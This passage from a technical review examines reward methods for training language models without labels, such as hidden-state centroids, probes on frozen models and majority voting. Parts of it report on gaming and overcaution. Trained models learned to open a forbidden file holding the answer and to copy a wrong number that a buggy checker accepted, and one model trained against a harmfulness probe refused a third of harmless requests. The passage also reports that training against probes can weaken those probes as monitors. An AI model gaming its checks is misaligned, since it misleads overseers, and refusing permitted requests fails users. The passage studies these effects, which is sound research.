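| −6° | Wrong | 2% | 0.86 | +0.59 | −0.77 |
| 55° | Right | 0.2% | 0.15 | −1.10 | +1.29 |
| 60° | Right | 0.02% | 0.07 | −1.28 | +1.29 |
| 65° | Right | 0.002% | 0.00 | −1.46 | +1.29 |

Training on this group makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. The algorithm would compute the same weights, rewards and advantages if the five responses near 0 degrees were the correct ones.

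A majority vote would have a very similar effect, giving each of the five wrong responses an advantage of +0.77 and each of the three right ones −1.29. The hidden states add some variation within each cluster, but they don't change which cluster wins. The section on majority voting covers the effects of repeated training on such votes.

### Other ways to find the centre

Zhang and colleagues compared their algorithm with three alternatives. The simplest keeps the plain average as the centroid, without reweighting. Another divides the responses into two clusters using k-means, a standard clustering method, and rewards closeness to the centre of the "quality" cluster.

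The remaining alternative builds a table of the cosine similarity between every pair of responses. The table's principal eigenvector gives each response a score, which is high if the response resembles other high-scoring responses. For normalised states, the scores are proportional to $\tilde h_i \cdot u$, where $u$ is the direction that best fits all the states in the group. This method therefore also measures closeness to a central direction.

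| Method | Central direction in the invented group | GSM8K, 0.6B model | GSM8K, 1.7B | GSM8K, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 22° | 57.1% | 68.5% | 77.9% |
| k-means | 0° or 60° | 58.9% | 70.1% | 79.2% |
| Principal eigenvector | 18° | 59.4% | 71.6% | 80.6% |
| Iterative centroid | 3° | 61.3% | 73.9% | 82.3% |

In the invented group, the average and the eigenvector also rank every wrong response above every right one. K-means separates the two clusters perfectly, but that doesn't identify which one is good. Zhang and colleagues describe it as finding the dominant pattern, which in this group is the mistake.

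The four methods rank in the same order at all three model sizes, which is some evidence that the reweighting helps. But the margins are small. The iterative method beats the eigenvector by about two points, while testing on 1,000 questions gives each score a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points, and the comparison has no error bars. The reported times are also a little strange. Training the smallest model took 431 minutes with the iterative method and 452 with the plain average, even though the iterative method computes that average first and then does more work. Something else, such as response length, must have affected the times.

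A separate comparison varied which hidden states the calculation uses. With the smallest model, using the last token's hidden state gave 61.3% accuracy, an average over all tokens gave 58.7%, and a weighted average over selected tokens, such as mathematical operators and the word "therefore", gave 57.1%. The ranking was the same for the larger models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that information about whether the reasoning is correct is concentrated in the final state.

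### Whether states cluster by truth or by answer

Other work suggests that a model's hidden states cluster by the answer it gives, whether or not that answer is right. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four models 2,256 factual questions whose answers recur, such as a person's country of citizenship. For each answer, he averaged a model's hidden states over all the questions to which it gave that answer, whether it was right or wrong. He then checked which average the hidden states for new questions were closest to.

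For 86% to 94% of the questions, the closest average late in the network belonged to the answer the model was about to give. When Rana built the averages from the true answers instead, they identified the true answer for only 61% to 75%. He also moved the states of correctly answered questions toward the average for another answer, and the model switched to that answer in 68% to 89% of cases. A wrong answer therefore has its own region, which the model uses in the same way as a right answer's region.

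These were short factual questions, and Rana read the model's state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. Latent-GRPO compares many responses to one prompt and reads the state for each after a chain of reasoning. The same pattern may hold there, though this is an inference. If it does, a group that mostly agrees on a wrong answer will look like the invented group.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, come closest to an independent check of the original claim. They sampled ten responses to each of 1,000 maths problems from Qwen3-4B, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained, and measured the cosine similarity between last-layer states for pairs of responses. They looked at three positions in the text:

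- Just before the formatting command that marks the final answer, pairs of correct responses were clearly more similar than other pairs.
- At the start of the answer itself, nearly all pairs were close to identical.
- At the last token of the response, the distributions for correct and incorrect pairs overlapped, with "no useful structure".

Latent-GRPO takes its reward from the last of these positions, where Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining similarity to formatting. Their result casts doubt on whether clusters at the last token reflect correctness across many questions. It does not refute the earlier result, because they used harder problems than those in GSM8K and measured similarity between pairs, not distance from a centroid.

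The position just before the answer looks more promising, but the comparison there has the same ambiguity. Correct responses to a problem could cluster more tightly just because they all share an answer, which incorrect responses often don't. A better test would measure whether incorrect responses that share an answer are as tightly packed as correct ones. Neither *Right Makes Might* nor *Silence the Judge* reports such a test.

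Wang and colleagues used their finding to improve training with labels. They kept the usual reward for correct answers and added a small term that pulled the states of correct responses together just before the answer. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on four competition benchmarks rose from 41.7% to 49.7%. Pulling all responses together, right or wrong, gave 42.6%, and pulling correct responses together at the last token gave 41.0%. The benefit seems to depend on knowing which responses are correct and on pulling their states together at the right position.

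Pushing all the responses apart raised accuracy to 45.3%, more than pulling them all together did. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation less well, because they argue that pushing responses apart works against the states' natural convergence. The benchmarks are small and the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so differences of a few points may be noise.

The importance of formatting suggests that a model could also earn the reward by ending its responses the same way. The last token of a typical response closes the text, and its hidden state helps predict what follows, which is much the same for every finished response. If most responses in a group end with the same stock sentence and a boxed answer, even a correct response may lie farther from the centroid if it ends with a caveat or an extra check. Training could then favour uniform endings without improving the reasoning.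 This is an inference from how the reward works, and no experiment has tested it.

The average reward would be a poor sign of such a drift, because min-max scaling gives 1 to the closest response in every group and 0 to the farthest, however similar the responses have become. The unscaled distances would show the states converging, but not whether the cause was better reasoning, a shared mistake or a standard ending.

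### How tiny differences become full-sized advantages

Min-max scaling looks like a safeguard, and Zhang and colleagues say that it keeps training stable. With GRPO it has almost no effect on the update. Scaling changes each raw reward $R_i$ into $aR_i + b$, where $a = 1/(d_{\max} - d_{\min})$ and $b$ is a constant for the group. The mean becomes $a\,\text{mean}(R) + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\,\text{std}(R)$, so the advantage is

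$$A_i' = \frac{aR_i + b - (a\,\text{mean}(R) + b)}{a\,\text{std}(R) + \epsilon} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon/a}$$

The only difference from the ordinary formula is that $\epsilon/a$ replaces $\epsilon$. When the distances in a group are close together, $a$ is large, so $\epsilon/a$ is even smaller than $\epsilon$. Without scaling, $\epsilon$ would at least shrink the advantages when the differences were minute, but scaling removes that protection.

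This matters most when all the responses agree. A majority vote would then leave the model unchanged, but the hidden states still differ slightly because the responses use different words, and Latent-GRPO turns those differences into advantages of ordinary size. Unanimous groups must be common on easy questions. About three in four random groups of eight from the 1,000 GSM8K responses would contain none of the 34 incorrect ones.

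The iterative algorithm may make the effect more extreme. Suppose that eight agreeing responses lie at distances of 0.200, 0.202 and so on up to 0.214 from the first centroid. The standard deviation is only 0.0046, so the bell-shaped curve falls steeply enough to give the closest response more than 99.99% of the weight, and the centroid moves almost onto it. If the states differ from the average in unrelated directions, as random differences in a space with 1,024 dimensions tend to, the other seven are now all about 0.3 from the centroid. The next update barely moves the centroid, because the seven together get only about 7% of the weight.

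The closest response gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4 each, although all eight gave the same answer. These values follow from the published algorithm, but the published settings also list a temperature of 0.5 that does not appear in it, so the actual code may weight the states differently.

Experiments with other rewards show that this kind of amplification can ruin a model. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3. When all five responses to a problem were wrong, their rewards differed only by length, so the shortest got a large positive advantage. Accuracy fell from about 72% to an average of 8% over four runs after 40 training steps, and the final responses were about 3 to 18 tokens long. When Yu ignored groups whose responses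 were all right or all wrong, accuracy reached 75%.

He then kept all the groups but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, as in the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO. Accuracy ended at 72% in a single run. In groups where every answer was wrong, the advantages shrank from about ±1.4 to ±0.12, while groups with both right and wrong answers still had advantages of about ±0.7. With a 7-billion-parameter model and harder maths problems, accuracy ended at 0% with the division and 67.5% without it. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) also identifies the division as the cause of collapse, in agents trained on long tasks they rarely complete.

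*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that the division is harmful when the responses in a group are nearly equal in quality, because most of the spread in their rewards is then noise, which the division amplifies. Removing the division improved both quality and diversity with a learned reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

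Removing the amplification from Latent-GRPO would require dropping both the division and the min-max scaling, which stretches every group to the full range from 0 to 1. Amplification does not always cause a collapse, though. When Yu reversed the penalty so that longer wrong answers scored better, accuracy stayed at about 74%, perhaps because padding a response leaves the answer in place while cutting removes it. The harm to a model trained on hidden-state distances would likewise depend on what brings a response closer to the centroid, which nobody has measured.

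### Results of training

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with groups of eight responses. The training sets had 2,000 problems from GSM8K, 3,000 competition problems from MATH, and 4,500 problems from Open-Platypus, which mixes mathematics, science and logic. For comparison, they also used two other rewards, one from GPT-4o judging each response right or wrong and one from a rule comparing the final answer with the correct one. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems, with minutes per pass through the training set in brackets.

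| Training set | Model | GPT-4o judge | Rule with labels | Latent-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6B | 53.5% (768) | 58.4% (435) | 61.3% (431) |
| GSM8K | 1.7B | 64.2% (1,033) | 71.6% (489) | 73.9% (492) |
| GSM8K | 4B | 72.1% (1,412) | 79.9% (651) | 82.3% (658) |
| MATH | 0.6B | 52.9% (1,224) | 55.6% (723) | 58.5% (719) |
| MATH | 1.7B | 65.8% (1,608) | 42.1% (814) | 78.5% (812) |
| MATH | 4B | 77.4% (2,357) | 62.6% (1,085) | 77.5% (1,081) |
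| Open-Platypus | 0.6B | 34.5% (1,938) | – | 40.6% (1,079) |
| Open-Platypus | 1.7B | 56.7% (2,573) | – | 64.8% (1,219) |
| Open-Platypus | 4B | 65.2% (3,522) | – | 78.1% (1,633) |

Latent-GRPO is about as fast as the rule, so its claimed doubling of speed holds only in comparison with the judge, which was limited to two queries a second. One pass through GSM8K produces 16,000 responses, which take 133 minutes to submit at that rate. Using the judge instead of the rule added 334 minutes for the smallest model and 760 for the largest, so most of the extra time must come from something other than the rate limit. Zhang and colleagues also report a delay of one to two minutes per call.

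On GSM8K, Latent-GRPO beats training with correct labels by two to three points at every model size. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the continuous reward, which distinguishes between responses that a rule would score equally. They may be right, but each gap is small enough to be sampling error, and distinguishing between such responses also creates advantages out of noise.

None of Zhang and colleagues' experiments trains a model with a reward based on a majority vote, which would be the most useful comparison. Such a reward would also need no labels and almost no extra time, and most of its pseudo-labels would be correct on questions that the model usually gets right. Zhang and colleagues claim that hidden states provide richer information than a comparison of final answers, but without this experiment, the gains could come entirely from agreement between responses.

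On MATH, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with correct labels scored 42.1%, well below the 55.6% of the 0.6-billion-parameter model trained the same way. The larger model did much better with the fallible judge than with the labels. A plausible explanation is that the rule failed to recognise correct answers written in an unexpected form, or that this run went wrong in some other way. In either case, Latent-GRPO's 36-point lead over the rule is weak evidence for the value of hidden states. Oddly, after training with Latent-GRPO, the larger model scored higher on competition problems (78.5%) than on grade-school ones (73.9%).

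The table does not include the models' accuracy before training, so it cannot show how much any of the rewards helped. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives GSM8K scores of 59.6%, 75.4% and 87.8% for the three pretrained models before instruction tuning. After Latent-GRPO, the instruction-tuned versions scored 61.3%, 73.9% and 82.3%. The prompts and test questions may differ, so the lower scores don't prove that training made the larger models worse, but it is unclear whether those models improved at all.

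Zhang and colleagues also trained on a mixture of reasoning datasets and tested on benchmarks outside the training data. They conclude that the method preserves or improves general ability. However, the smallest model's score on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, fell from 77.6% to 67.3% with the hidden-state reward and to 65.9% with the judge's reward.

The starting scores in that experiment may not be comparable with the later ones. The 77.6% matches the score that the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives for the finished model in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. But the smallest model's starting scores on two general benchmarks, MMLU (52.8%) and BBH (41.5%), match those of the pretrained version, so the row labelled "Base" seems to combine scores from two versions of the model. That could explain the apparent fall on MATH-500, and it also weakens the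 evidence for gains elsewhere. For example, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rise on BBH from 54.5% to 68.7% starts from a pretrained score, although the training began from an instruction-tuned model.

The comparison with the judge does not have this problem, since both models went through the same procedure. Latent-GRPO's average score over the five benchmarks was higher than the judge's by 1.2 points for the smallest model, 0.1 for the middle one and 1.9 for the largest. Llama 3.2 3B, from another model family, also did better with Latent-GRPO than with the judge, by 7 points on GSM8K and 9 on MATH, but that experiment has no comparison with labels.

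The training runs were fairly short, with two passes through a few thousand problems. A KL penalty of 0.1, two and a half times the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, held each model close to its starting point. The voting reward studied by He and colleagues matched real labels early in a longer run but failed later, so the absence of a collapse in Latent-GRPO's runs is weak evidence about longer training. No independent group appears to have published a replication by early October 2026.

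### Related rewards

Several other methods reward agreement in more than the final answer. According to *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026), CoVo divides a response into steps and measures how far each intermediate state is from each candidate answer. It combines these distances into one vector per response, adds up the vectors of all responses with the same final answer, and bases their reward on the length of the sum. Responses with the same answer therefore get the same value for this part of the reward, whether the answer is right or wrong. CoVo adds a separate "curiosity" reward based on how likely the transitions between steps are.

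*CoRE* (2026) looks for agreement without using hidden states. It represents the reasoning by its words and short phrases, giving more weight to those that are rare elsewhere. It combines this with the final answers and the model's average confidence in its tokens. *SARL* (2026) bases its reward on the structure of the reasoning and aims to cover open-ended tasks, where responses may have no final answer to compare.

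## Rewards from probes on a frozen model

Latent-GRPO cannot distinguish a correct cluster of responses from a popular one, because it takes its reference point from the responses it is scoring. Several other methods also use hidden states, but they first train a probe or record where good and bad responses lie, and then keep the probe or those positions fixed. Most need labels for this first step, so their rewards are not purely intrinsic, but the labels are collected only once and don't have to cover every response in a training run.

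### Probes that reward corrections

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, trained Gemma 3 12B to hallucinate less, meaning to state fewer false claims as fact. A long factual answer from Gemma contains about 60 checkable claims, and checking each one can require a web search. That is too expensive for a reward that training must compute many thousands of times, so the researchers ran a limited number of checks and trained probes to predict the results.

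The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search. It marked the checkable claims in Gemma's answers to questions about biology, law, history and other subjects, and graded each claim as supported or hallucinated. It also graded Gemma's attempts to repair false claims. Four probes learned to predict these labels from the hidden states of the original Gemma:

| Probe | What it estimates | Role |
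|---|---|---|
| Localization | Which tokens make up a claim | Finding claims |
| Classification | Whether the claim is a hallucination | Choosing claims to repair |
| Retraction | Whether Gemma properly withdrew the claim | Reward |
| Correction | Whether Gemma replaced it with a true one | Reward |

When the classification probe flags a claim, a separate prompt tells Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it. The reward for the reply is the product of three scores, for legibility, relevance and the quality of the repair. The original Gemma judges the first two in text, and the retraction or correction probe supplies the third. A reply that the probe scores at 0.9 therefore gets no reward if it is off topic. Because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, a further term keeps the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60:40.

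After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model on held-out questions, but only 10 points came from Gemma making fewer false claims unaided. Inserting repairs into an answer while Gemma was still writing it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for another 35 points, and the repairs themselves accounted for 13. The original Gemma, given the same monitoring and inserted repairs but no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of about 31%, more than half of the full improvement.

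The complete system also samples 32 repairs for each flagged claim and uses the reward probes to choose one. In a separate test with 256 samples from the original Gemma, choosing by probe gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than choosing by Gemma's own written grades. Prasad and colleagues conclude that probing the hidden states ranks the repairs better than asking the model to grade them. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, and Gemma wrote its grades without the help of those labels.

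Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, not counting the labels that the probes needed beforehand. The researchers estimate that using Gemini as the judge would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on the company's website, puts the cost of the whole run at roughly $2,500, which is hard to reconcile with $3,818 for the rewards alone.

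Gemini also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools it had used to produce the labels. If it consistently mistook some false claims for true ones, the probes would learn the same error and the evaluation would not reveal it. The researchers checked some of the grades by hand. They also ruled out the simplest way of gaming the measure, making fewer claims, since the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6.

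### Why a frozen copy does the reading

During training, a separate copy of the original Gemma reads each repair, and the reward probes score the copy's hidden states. The copy's weights never change. Let $r_\phi(y)$ be the probe's score for a response $y$ when a model with weights $\phi$ reads it. If the model in training, with weights $\theta$, did the reading as well as the writing, the gradient of the average reward would have two parts:

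$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(y)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$. The first part makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second changes the model's hidden states so that the same text scores higher. With a frozen copy, the score of a given text does not depend on $\theta$, so the second part is zero and the model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes.

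Treating each score as a plain number also drops the second part, even if the probe still reads the current model. But the probe's score for the same text then changes after every update, because the new weights produce different hidden states. The score changes even when the probe plays no part in training. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe fitted to the base model scored 0.864 on that model and 0.714 after GRPO training with a coding reward. A probe refitted to the trained model scored 0.792, recovering about half of the loss.

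*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training against a reading of the model's own activations can make that reading unreliable. The activations move further in some experiments than in others. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a direction in the hidden states that distinguishes sentences about taking shortcuts from similar sentences about honest work. After reinforcement learning on coding problems, the direction was almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. These models had not been trained against the direction, so the result is little evidence of what such training would do.

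Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared the options directly in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a later paper from Goodfire. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to combine given numbers into a target value. The target was also in a file the model had been told not to open. With ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. They then subtracted a score for prohibited behaviour from the reward. One version came from a probe trained on labelled examples of prohibited and permitted actions, and another from the average difference between honest and cheating solutions to programming tasks.

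The penalty nearly eliminated the cheating regardless of where the score came from, and honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. The setups differed in how well the original probe still worked on the trained model. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when training used both parts of the gradient. It stayed between 87% and 90% when the score came from a frozen model, and also when the score came from the current model but training left out the second part of the gradient. In this experiment, leaving out that part did more to preserve the probe's accuracy than freezing the model did.

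On a new set of chess puzzles with another forbidden file, models trained with the frozen reader solved 71% honestly, compared with 48% to 60% for models that had read their own hidden states. But the frozen reader was also a different, larger Qwen model, so freezing may not be the reason.

### What a fixed reading can still reward

A frozen copy gives the same text the same score throughout training, but the score may still be wrong. The probe learned from the original model's responses, and training moves the model toward responses that may be rare or absent among them. If some of these score well for the wrong reason, the reward will encourage them. A model can exploit a fixed confidence scorer in the same way, as the section on confidence rewards describes.

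Fel and colleagues' work on harmful requests comes close to this problem. They took the average difference between hidden states for harmful and safe answers in a labelled dataset, and used it as the entire reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. For Mistral 7B, the results were as follows:

| Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
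| None (original model) | 0.70 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Probe on the current model, both parts of the gradient | 0.16 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Average difference on the current model, second part left out | 0.01 | 72% | 0.84 |
| Average difference on a frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |

The last column gives the probability that the original probe ranks a harmful answer above a safe one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Training with the frozen copy kept this probability high and harmfulness near zero, but the model also refused a third of the harmless requests in the test. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so it scores well even when the request is harmless.

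The researchers got these results even after choosing checkpoints that answered at least 80% of a different set of safe requests. Choosing those checkpoints required another kind of label, and the researchers could not have determined when to stop from the reward alone. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a similar gap in robot control, where selecting actions with a higher reward from internal features did not make the robot succeed more often.

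Goodfire's hallucination run shows no such decline. Gemini's grades for the repairs kept improving through training, and the rate of successful corrections was still rising at step 360. The requirement for legible, relevant replies may have helped, because it rules out some strange text that a probe might score highly. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation could change the result.

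A better way to look for this fault is to grade the responses with something other than the probe. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, did this in experiments on padding, the reasoning a model writes after it has settled on an answer. To label padding, they interrupted each response after every step and told the model to answer immediately. They counted every step after the first correct answer as padding. This method needs answer keys or test cases to recognise a correct answer, but no human annotation.

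A probe learned these labels from the original model's hidden states. During GRPO, a frozen copy of that model read each response, and if the response's average padding score was too high, its reward and advantage were both set to zero. Suppose two of four responses are correct. Normally, the correct ones would each get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the probe rejects one correct response for padding, the other correct response gets +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58 each. The rejected response gets 0, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it.

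On a set of programming problems, the share of responses that the probe classified as padded fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4.1, which did not see the probe's scores, rated 73% of responses free of padding, up from 49%. A second judge, which compared responses in pairs, found more padding in the ordinary model's response in 57% of cases. The improvement is therefore probably real, but it looks larger by the probe's measure than in the pairwise comparison.

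The filter's effect on correctness is less clear. At the end of training, the filtered model solved 24 of the 131 test problems and the ordinary model solved 28. Each model was trained only once, so the difference could be chance, but the filter could also have caused it, because discarding padded responses also discards many correct ones. In the ordinary model, the third of responses with the most padding were correct about 33% of the time, compared with about 9% for the third with the least.

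Some cheating can be detected without reading hidden states. In a small arithmetic experiment, a reward checker with a deliberate bug accepted a wrong number supplied in the prompt, and a model with half a billion parameters soon copied that number every time. A probe separated copied answers from honest ones almost perfectly, but comparing the answer with the prompt did so perfectly and took almost no compute. When the checker also required written steps, the model never learned to fake them, so the experiment could not test the probe on cheating that is harder to see. In Fel and colleagues' experiment with a forbidden file, a log of opened files would also reveal the cheating just as well as a probe.

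### Clusters of past successes and failures

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, use labels in a simpler way, without training a probe. Their method works with models that mark where their reasoning begins and ends. It takes the hidden states from every layer at both points and subtracts one set from the other:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}$$

The subtraction is meant to remove what the prompt contributed and keep what the reasoning changed. Liang and colleagues sampled solutions to competition mathematics problems, and a rule that checks final answers labelled each one. They averaged $\Delta h$ over 10,000 correct solutions to get a success centroid and over 10,000 incorrect ones to get a failure centroid. For a new solution, the method measures the distance to each centroid, averaged over the $L$ layers:

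$$d(\Delta h, V) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\|\Delta h_\ell - V_\ell\right\|$$

CLUE classifies a solution as correct if the success centroid is closer. On solutions to AIME 2024 problems from Nemotron, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o when it judged the final part of the same solutions. For Polaris, a stronger model with 4 billion parameters, CLUE's accuracy was 81.1%. This is only slightly better than calling every solution correct, since about 79% of Polaris's solutions were.

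A more useful test is whether the method can choose among solutions to the same problem. Liang and colleagues sampled 64 solutions for each problem and compared the most frequent answer among all 64 with the most frequent among the 16 closest to the success centroid:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | 56.7% → 70.0% | 36.7% → 43.3% | 44.4% → 44.4% |
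| Polaris 4B | 80.0% → 80.0% | 80.0% → 83.3% | 56.6% → 59.6% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 90.0% → 93.3% | 83.3% → 86.7% | 61.1% → 62.6% |

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the largest gain is four problems and the two bigger models gain one at most. None of these models did worse with the method, which is encouraging, but most of the gains are small. For two other models, which had learned only by imitating worked solutions, the method barely matched an ordinary vote or did worse. Liang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning separates the two clusters because it penalises wrong answers, whereas imitation shows a model only good ones.

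CLUE computes its success centroid from earlier solutions that were checked and labelled correct, so unlike Latent-GRPO's centroid, it doesn't depend on the current group of responses. In the invented group from the previous section, Latent-GRPO's centroid moved to the five wrong responses. CLUE's success centroid would favour the three right ones if it lay near them, however few they were.

The comparison with that group slightly favors CLUE, because its centroids average over thousands of different problems, so they cannot mark where any one answer lies. They must capture something correct solutions share, but it is unclear what. It could partly be how easy the problem is, since easy problems supply more of the correct solutions. That would help classify solutions across problems but not choose among solutions to one problem, so the gains in the table are better evidence than the classification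 scores.

*Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, limits the method to tasks with a reliable signal of success or failure. It uses the method to choose among finished solutions and does not train a model on the distances. Training a model to get closer to the success centroid would optimize that measure much harder than choosing among solutions does, and the model might learn to reproduce whatever correct solutions now have in common without solving the task correctly.

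### Learning from deliberately damaged captions

Labels of this kind can also come from deliberately damaging a good response. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this for models that handle both images and text. They automatically changed a detail in captions from the web, for example turning a red fence blue, and trained a reward model to score the original above the altered version. Contrast-consistent search also compares two versions of a text, but without information about which is true, whereas this method assumes the original is better.

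The reward model is a single list of weights $w$ applied to the hidden states of a frozen Qwen model. It averages the states over the tokens of a response, at one layer, and multiplies by $w$ to get a score $s$. Training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,(s^+ - s^-)\right)$$

where $s^+$ is the score of an original caption, $s^-$ that of an altered one and $\beta$ a constant. The smallest version trains only 2,048 weights. No human preferences enter this training, but the researchers did use a labelled benchmark to choose the layer, which turned out to be well below the top. On a different benchmark, VL-RewardBench, the version with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with human preferences 72.4% of the time, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

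Because the Qwen model is frozen, the altered captions determine what the reward measures. Let $d$ be the hidden state of an original minus that of an altered caption. With a simple penalty on large weights, the best $w$ satisfies

$$w \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-\beta\, w \cdot d)\; d\right]$$

so $w$ is an average of the differences, with more weight on pairs that the reward model still tends to put in the wrong order. Suppose that a wrong colour changes only the first entry of a two-entry hidden state and a wrong number changes only the second. A reward model trained on wrong colours will then have weights like (1, 0) and cannot detect a wrong number.

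Li and colleagues tested this by training two reward models on different parts of the same data. The first was trained on the alterations that most reduced the match between image and caption, as measured by the older model CLIP, and the second on those that reduced it least. Their overall scores on the development benchmark were close, at 59.7% and 60.3%, even though they had learned different things. On VL-RewardBench, the first model scored lower than the second on hallucinations (72.0% against 78.4%) but higher on reasoning (63.4% against 56.8%).

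A reward model can learn the wrong features when its training pairs differ in more than accuracy. When the researchers paired human-written captions with model-written ones, the reward model scored 36% on the development benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. It also preferred captions with more hallucinations. The two sets of captions also differed in style and length, and the reward model evidently learned some of those differences.

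Benchmark scores also did not predict which reward model would be best at choosing among a model's own responses. In a test on hard questions about images, majority vote, which picks the most frequent of 16 answers, was wrong on 32% of the questions. Choosing with the 2-billion-parameter reward model was 10.8 points more accurate than majority vote. Choosing with the 8-billion-parameter one was 7.2 points more accurate, although that model had scored higher on the benchmarks. Choosing the answer to which an untrained model assigned the highest probability was 9.2 points more accurate. On two standard question sets where majority vote was more reliable, it was more accurate than the reward model by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

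Training the reward model on altered captions did little to help it choose among a model's captions, perhaps because a model's real mistakes differ from automatically generated ones. Li and colleagues therefore retrained it on the captioning model's own responses, labelled by automatic checks such as whether a caption mentions an object missing from the photograph. Choosing captions with the retrained version reduced the share that mentioned a missing object by 5.1 percentage points, but the version's score on VL-RewardBench fell from 66.9% to 61.5%. The same check supplied the labels and measured the improvement, so the result is evidence that the captions mentioned fewer missing objects, but not that they were more accurate in general.

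Li and colleagues also used the original reward model to train a captioning model, though only for one round and without reinforcement learning. They paired the captioning model's own responses and trained it to prefer whichever one the reward model scored higher. The share of captions mentioning absent objects fell from 44.6% to 39.0%. Choosing the preferred response at random still reduced the share to 41.2%, so the reward model accounts for only about two points of the improvement.

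## Majority voting and the drift toward the most common answer

A voting reward goes to every response that gives the group's most common answer, and it needs neither a probe nor hidden states. Zuo and colleagues introduced the best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in April 2025. "Test-time" means the model trains on the test's own questions, without their answers, and then takes the test.

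### Rewarding the majority answer

Let $a_i$ be the final answer of rollout $i$ in a group of $N$. The majority answer and the reward are

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a] \qquad R_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = a^{*}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For each question, Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses to find the majority answer and then trained on 32 of them with GRPO. They trained separately on each benchmark, with the following changes in average accuracy (AMC is another mathematics competition):

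| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Mathematics scores rose a lot, but GPQA scores hardly moved. GPQA questions have four options, so wrong answers scatter less than when the answer can be any number. This makes lucky hits rarer, which may be part of the reason.

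This method can raise a model's accuracy above that of its original majority vote, even though the reward teaches the model to give its most common answer every time. After training on AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy was more than 20 points above that of its original vote among 16 responses. On MATH-500, the 7B model improved almost as fast as one trained on the test's true answers. Zuo and colleagues point out that the method takes a new vote at every step, so the pseudo-labels can improve along with the model.

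Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematical skill. Before training, the 1.5B model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones. If weak mathematical skill were the cause, it should have done better on the easiest problems. Its responses to those problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. Training on them cut the average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy to 71.2%. The original model may often have rambled or reached the token limit before finishing, and majority voting can correct that when the finished responses mostly agree. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

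### Rewarding the size of a cluster

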